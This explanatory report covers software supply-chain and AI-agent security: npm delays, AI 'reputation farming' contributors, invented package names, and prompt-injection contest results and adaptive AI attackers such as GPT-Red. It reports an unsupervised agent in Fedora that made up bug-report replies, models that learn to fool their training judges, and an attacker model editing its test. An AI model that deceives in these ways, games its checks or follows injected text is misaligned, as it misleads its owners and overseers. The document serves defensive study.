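If a worm spreads in minutes and people need a day or two to find it, delaying the spread can help. GitHub, which runs npm, introduced several such delays in 2026. If the owner of an important npm account changes its email address or uses a recovery code, nobody can publish from that account for 72 hours. GitHub's automatic update service now waits until a new version is three days old before proposing it, unless it is a security fix.

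People and programs download the package keyv 154 million times a week, or about 917,000 times an hour. If one download in 100 fetched a malicious new version, an hour's delay in removing it would mean more than 9,000 infected downloads. A project that waits three days before installing a new version would avoid every attack that somebody discovers within two days.

The wait helps only if somebody examines the code in the meantime. If every developer waited and nobody looked, the harm would start three days later. Security companies now inspect new packages as they appear, so the warning doesn't have to come from a victim.

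InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that the changes revived an argument about whether delays or digital signatures protect users better. A signature proves where a package came from, which is little help if attackers have compromised the source. ChainDrop's first malicious release came through npm's own mechanism for trusted publishers, because the attackers had taken over the process that produced keyv's releases. A delay still gives people time to notice a release like that.

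GitHub is also stopping packages from running code automatically during installation, which many worms relied on to spread quickly. Worms can still spread without it. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a worm that struck npm and PyPI together in September 2026 activated only when somebody ran the infected code.

### A hundred patient contributors

AI could make the xz method cheaper. Suppose a false contributor has to work ten hours a week for two years, or roughly 1,000 hours, to win control of a project. At $50 an hour, that costs $50,000. If an AI agent could do the same work for $500, the attacker could run 100 of them for the same money. If each had a 2% chance of gaining control unnoticed, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded.

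The 87% figure depends on the contributors succeeding or failing independently. A hundred copies of the same AI agent may share habits, so a project that catches one could help others recognise the rest. The attacker would also still have to wait two years, so a campaign that began in early 2026 would not succeed until 2028. We can therefore infer little from the absence so far of an AI-run attack like the one on xz.

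AI agents have begun building track records as open-source contributors. In February 2026, one calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, and offered to help. It mentioned at least six contributions that had been accepted into OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, warned of "reputation farming", although there was no sign that these contributions were malicious (CSO Online, *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent*, 2026).

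In May, Fedora developers found that an unsupervised AI agent had been active in their project for weeks. It had reassigned some bug reports and made up replies to others, and one of its changes had gone into the program that installs Fedora (Kunal, 2026, *Rogue AI Agent Wrecked Fedora's Installer*). One accepted change is far from control of a project, but it shows that busy reviewers may accept work from a contributor whose other activity should worry them.

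Projects could demand a longer record before they hand over control, say four years instead of two. That would delay every attacker, but it would also delay honest newcomers, and an overworked volunteer like Collin may need help now. Large companies can instead screen proposed changes. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes how the software company Datadog screens nearly 10,000 a week and caught malicious ones from an AI agent.

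### Packages that AI coding tools invent

AI can also lead developers off the safe route without their noticing. Coding tools sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for somebody to install it.

Churilov gave five AI models nearly 40,000 programming tasks each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. An earlier study of 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All five models invented the same name in 104 cases, so a malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies' tools.

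Attackers seem to have made little use of the package names that models invent. Of 2,282 invented names, only 25, or about 1%, had been registered six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. This had no visible effect, though the study could have detected only a large one. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found malware.

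The obstacle is probably limited reach, not cost. An invented name reaches only the developers who happen to receive it and don't check it, while a stolen account can reach millions. Churilov estimates that collecting invented names on this scale costs about $1,160, and registering them is free.

A coding tool can check whether a package exists before recommending it, and *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes a way to stop models from writing the names of packages that don't exist. Checking for existence stops working once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested smaller models that run on a developer's own computer, and half of the suspicious names it flagged already belonged to poor imitations of well-known projects. Its detector therefore also examines what the registry records about each package. A tool that refused packages less than a year old would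 avoid most newly registered traps, but it would also reject some good new packages.

### Fake reviews and fake shops

Reviews help people choose an app, and AI makes fake ones very cheap. Suppose a harmful app has 1,000 honest ratings that average two stars. Its developer could raise the average to four with 2,000 fake five-star reviews. If each review costs as much to generate as a tailored phishing email (0.2 to 0.4 cents), all 2,000 would cost $4 to $8.

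Each review also needs an account. If the store counts only ratings from accounts with two years of normal use, the developer needs 2,000 such accounts. AI agents make it cheaper to run many accounts at once, but they can't make a new account two years old. The developer would have to create the accounts two years in advance, or buy or steal them from honest users. Google blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews in 2025, though outsiders can't tell how many it missed.

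AI can produce a convincing online shop just as easily. The buyer's safe route is mainly the payment method. A buyer who pays by card can ask for a chargeback, and the shop needs a bank to collect card payments, as the spammers did. A fake shop avoids both obstacles if it persuades the buyer to pay in cryptocurrency.

### Whether operators can screen everything

Operators have AI as well. Google has added its latest generative models to its review of new apps to help staff find complex malicious patterns. An operator also sees every submission, while each attacker mostly sees their own.

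Suppose an automatic check stops 99% of malicious packages. An attacker who submits ten has about a 10% chance of getting at least one through. With 500 variations written by AI, the chance is over 99%. But the operator would see hundreds of similar failures, and could block the whole group or have a person review anything like them. To avoid this, the attacker would need to make the packages look unrelated and publish them from many accounts.

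The check also has to catch known malware. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 four packages got past the scan with exactly the same malicious code as an attack in May. Security companies had published descriptions of that code months earlier, so the failure reflects how npm ran its checks more than the attackers' skill.

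### Depending on a few operators

Google is making it harder to install Android apps from developers whose identity it hasn't verified. Since 30 September 2026, participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have had to offer only apps from verified developers (Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The rule starts to spread worldwide in January 2027 and will eventually cover every source of apps, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. People will still be able to install other apps, but only after extra steps and a 24-hour wait (Bonggolto (2026), in *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*).

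The wait should help against scammers who hurry a victim over the phone, much as a bank's hold on a payment does. With verification, a banned developer needs a new identity as well as a new account. Forged documents would weaken that protection, as they weaken banks' checks on new customers.

The Keep Android Open campaign objects that developers will have to pay Google, accept its terms and show government identification, even to share an app with friends. Google offers students and hobbyists a free account that requires no identification and lets them share apps on up to 20 devices. This reduces the burden on them, but Google still decides whose software people can easily install on phones they own.

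Relying on one operator also makes a failure larger. Suppose one route has a billion users and a 1% chance each year of a failure that harms them all, while 100 smaller routes have 10 million users each and a 5% chance of such a failure. Failures of the large route harm 10 million people a year on average, and failures of the small ones harm 50 million. An individual is therefore safer on the large route, but when it fails, a billion people need help in the same week.

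## AI agents that can be hijacked by what they read

In the LessWrong discussion of insecure domains, the author expected that an expert could take over any AI agent within minutes, while people used agents every day to order 500 chocolate cupcakes. An agent that orders cupcakes has to read the bakery's website, its customers' reviews and perhaps an email from the shop. Anyone who can write in one of those places can add text meant to make the agent follow their instructions instead of its owner's, an attack called *prompt injection*.

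Hijacking works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that the owner's request and the web page it reads reach the model together, with markers to separate them. An ordinary program has fixed rules about which part is a command, whereas a model has only learned from examples to treat the parts differently. Nobody can reliably predict how it will handle text unlike those examples.

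Training the model to ignore every instruction it reads would not solve the problem, because many instructions are legitimate. A bakery's page may tell customers to choose a delivery date before paying, and an agent that ignored this could not place the order.

### How often attacks succeed

Companies test their agents by *red-teaming*, or attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in material from third parties succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

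*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a later contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

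These rates overstate the danger of a single attempt in real life. Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would have to guess much of this.

The best models have improved since then. Willison (2025) noted that in August 2025, 23.6% of 123 test attacks worked against an early version of Anthropic's browser agent without added protections. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Opus 5, had made its largest gains in agent safety on prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's test, attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

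The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129. Google also doubts that a permanent fix is near. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

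Results also depend on where an agent works and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some attacks must have been far less likely to succeed than others.

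Many people use older or cheaper models, which are easier to hijack. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 mostly older models, and 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the attacker only 8.4% of the time, but it completed just 52.6% of its tasks when under attack, down from 75.0%. An attacker who can't take over an agent may still stop it from doing its job. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tested two coding agents running older models, attacks hijacked one in 7 of 30 cases and the other in 5 of 30.

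### Attackers that learn from each failure

Researchers used to test defences with attacks written in advance. A real attacker can study the defence first and keep changing the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve popular defences this way, and the attacks' success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

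Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether AI could find attacks that people had missed. By autumn 2026, attacks from the Gray Swan contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. The researchers had 16 AI agents search for new attacks and share notes, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which no attack hijacked the model.

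| Model under attack | Weakest attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese open model | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Defence has roughly kept pace with attack within the Gemini family. When each model faced an attacker built on the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted the attack in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and 4 Argon in 87%. People whose agents run on a model much weaker than the attacker's are most at risk.

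This test was harsher than real use because the researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model and chose harmless goals, such as making a tutoring assistant record somebody's blood pressure. The model might have refused a harmful action even after mistaking the attacker's text for an instruction. In a smaller test with those defences on, the agents hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

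*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to hijack agents by training it and several defenders against one another. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, earned a reward for each hijacking, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting and finishing their tasks. GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had in the same scenarios, and it successfully attacked OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant, so an AI attacker can help the defender if the defender has it first.

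Those tests examined models more often than finished products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new three-week Gray Swan contest with large prizes for hijacking the agent products that companies sell.

In *jailbreaking*, unlike prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to get a model to help with something harmful. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared models' safeguards against such misuse. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its tests, while FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. The results do not show how well the models resist prompt injection, but weak misuse safeguards make it easier to use a model to carry out attacks.

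### What limits the losses

These tests measure how often attackers can hijack an agent, not how much anybody loses. The real case Rescorla describes was mild. In 2025, a researcher found 18 scientific papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive review. It is unclear whether any of the papers got one.

Narrow permissions are the most dependable protection. An agent that can read email but not send it can't forward private messages by email, even if an attacker controls it completely. Rescorla therefore advises assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. Limiting permissions works equally well against a faster or cleverer attacker, but it also makes the agent less useful, and a series of permitted steps can still cause harm. Nor would it help with the 18 papers, whose authors wanted only a favourable review, because a reviewing tool has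 to be able to write one.

Asking the owner to confirm a purchase reduces what an attacker can earn. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents read a web page whose text hijacks 2% of them, and each agent can spend $50 without asking. The attacker could take $10,000. If every owner had to approve the purchase and one in 20 did so without noticing anything wrong, the attacker would take $500. The owner needs to see the seller and the amount on a screen that the agent does not control, because a hijacked agent could describe the purchase falsely.

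Confirming payments doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. In one of the contest's scenarios, the attacker had to make an assistant leave an email about an important contract deadline out of its summary and mark the email as read. The owner could have missed the deadline even though no money moved.

An agent's exposure also depends on who it deals with. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that using an agent to order goods is much safer than using one to sell them, because a buyer is exposed only to the shop it has chosen. GPT-Red's attack on a real vending machine run by an AI agent fits the warning about sellers. The claim about buyers is weaker, because an agent that compares shops online is exposed to far more people than the seller it chooses. Anthropic points out that every web page, document and advertisement a browser agent meets could contain an attack.

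Few agents may be worth hijacking so far. Herley's targeted attacker had to work out who was worth attacking, and someone who puts text on a web page seldom knows which agents will read it or what their owners let them do. But the attacker doesn't need to choose targets, because one page can reach every agent that visits it. As owners give agents more access to money and files, each successful hijacking will be worth more.

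Human attention has also limited attacks. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and a few skilled people seem to have disproportionately influenced the results. Suppose an email agent reads 100 messages a day, one message in 10,000 contains an attack, and 2% of attacks work. Its owner has about a 7% chance of a hijacking in a year. If AI made attacks a hundred times as common, the owner could expect about seven hijackings a year. Email filters would stop some of them, especially if the attackers sent everyone the same text.

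Some hijackings probably go unreported because the owner never notices them. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. The owner might find evidence in the agent's log, but these logs are long and few owners read them. The victim of a stolen card eventually sees a strange charge, but an owner whose agent has sent a private file to a stranger may see nothing unusual. A low number of recorded cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for agents than for cards.

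### The case against needing robust models

A model is *robust* if attackers can't reliably make it behave as they want. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, AAAI/ACM conference on AI and ethics, 2025) argues that most companies don't need robust models. The paper is mainly about models that classify things, such as spam filters, but much of the reasoning also applies to agents.

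Robustness has a price. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the result usually makes more ordinary mistakes. Suppose a normal model is right 95% of the time, 1% of its inputs are attacks and all of those attacks work. A robust model resists them but makes more mistakes on everything. If all mistakes cost the same, it is worth using only if it loses less than

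0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95 percentage points

of accuracy. That is before counting the extra cost of training.

The result changes greatly if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. The same comparison gives these limits, in percentage points, on how much accuracy is worth giving up.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | An attack costs the same as a mistake | An attack costs 100 times as much |
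|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 48 |

Raff and colleagues accept that attacks can do far more damage than mistakes, as when a fraudster moves borrowed money beyond the lender's reach. Their conclusion therefore depends mainly on attacks being rare, which they expect because criminals usually have easier methods. For example, someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could alter the medical record instead of constructing an image that deceives the hospital's AI.

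Raff and colleagues also think cheaper safeguards can often replace robustness. Fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a tax office's facial recognition and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have registered people in person and given each a digital key. For other systems, they recommend limiting who can use the model, adding fixed rules and having people check a random sample of its decisions.

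This argument is persuasive for a cupcake order. A spending limit takes almost no effort to set and works whether or not the model is robust. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for banks, governments and companies whose models many others build on, because attackers have more to gain there. They also warn that as companies fix their other weaknesses, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. AI attackers could make that happen sooner by making such attacks much less work.

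### When another AI system is the attacker

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2023) considers a case in which attacks are common. Developers often train one AI system by having another judge its answers. The system in training earns a reward whenever the judge approves, so it learns to produce answers the judge will approve, including bad ones that the judge mistakes for good.

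Suppose a judge wrongly approves one bad answer in 10,000. A person who submitted 100 bad answers would have about a 1% chance of getting one approved. If a training run produced a million bad answers, the judge would approve about 100 of them, and training would make answers like those more common. This can happen even if the system doesn't intend to deceive.

While training GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacking model has many ways to cheat, such as editing parts of the test that a real attacker could not reach. They had to check each attack automatically and withhold the reward from invalid ones. Otherwise, the model could have learned to exploit the test instead of the defender.

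Most of the safeguards Raff and colleagues recommend help little here. A developer can't limit how often the system consults its judge, because the training consists of those consultations. The system also has no easier route to take, because it is rewarded for the judge's approval. Human checks on a sample of answers still help, but Gleave and colleagues warn that the system may find the judge's mistakes faster than people can correct them, or learn to deceive the people too.

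They also doubt that greater ability will remove such weaknesses. In an earlier experiment, researchers at FAR.AI trained a program to beat KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go. Their program was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of games against a version that plays better than any human. This was surprising because Go programs train specifically to withstand an opponent.

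More recent evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are harder to hijack. In the test by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker and the most resistant model, which suggests that resistance can improve along with ability. But a swarm of agents built on the same model hijacked it in 34% of scenarios. Among the 13 models in the Gray Swan contest, ability and resistance were only weakly related.

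Gleave and colleagues think that a well-behaved AI system is not necessarily dangerous just because attackers can exploit it. They worry more about flawed judges, because a judge's flaws affect how the next system behaves. They would prefer to find training methods that work even when the judge is flawed. A judge that only tests the finished system is also safer than one that trains it, since the system gets no reward for finding the judge's mistakes. This protection weakens if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes.

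### Who pays for the cupcakes

Suppose an agent is asked by its owner to order 12 cupcakes by credit card, but hidden text on a web page makes it order 500 from an honest bakery for $1,500. The bakery bakes and delivers them before the owner notices.

If the hijacked agent had instead revealed the card number to a thief, the owner would owe nothing under the ordinary American rules for stolen card numbers. The cupcake order is less clear, because the owner gave the agent the card. American credit-card law protects cardholders against *unauthorised use*, which means use by a person who had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder got no benefit. This definition predates AI agents. The owner can argue that the agent had authority to buy only 12 cupcakes, while the bank can reply that the bakery had every reason to believe the order was genuine.

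If the bank accepts the owner's claim, it will normally reverse the payment through a chargeback, and the bakery loses $1,500 and 500 cupcakes. If the bank rejects the claim, the owner pays. The owner has a simpler case if the seller is a fraudster who delivers nothing, because a cardholder can dispute a payment for undelivered goods without proving who authorised it.

Debit cards and bank transfers may give the owner less protection. Regulation E generally does not cover payments made by someone the customer gave access to the account, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank could argue that an AI agent is like a relative who borrowed the card and spent too much.

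The company that provides an agent is often best placed to prevent losses from hijacking, because it can train the model to resist attacks and sees attacks on all its customers. But if its terms disclaim responsibility for those losses, as software licences usually do, it has less financial reason to act than British banks did after they were required to refund scam victims.

Requiring the owner to approve any order above $50 would have stopped the cupcake order before the bakery started baking. It would also create a record of who agreed to what. An owner who approved an order without reading it would then find it harder to get the money back, as European cardholders do when they appear to have confirmed a fraudulent payment.
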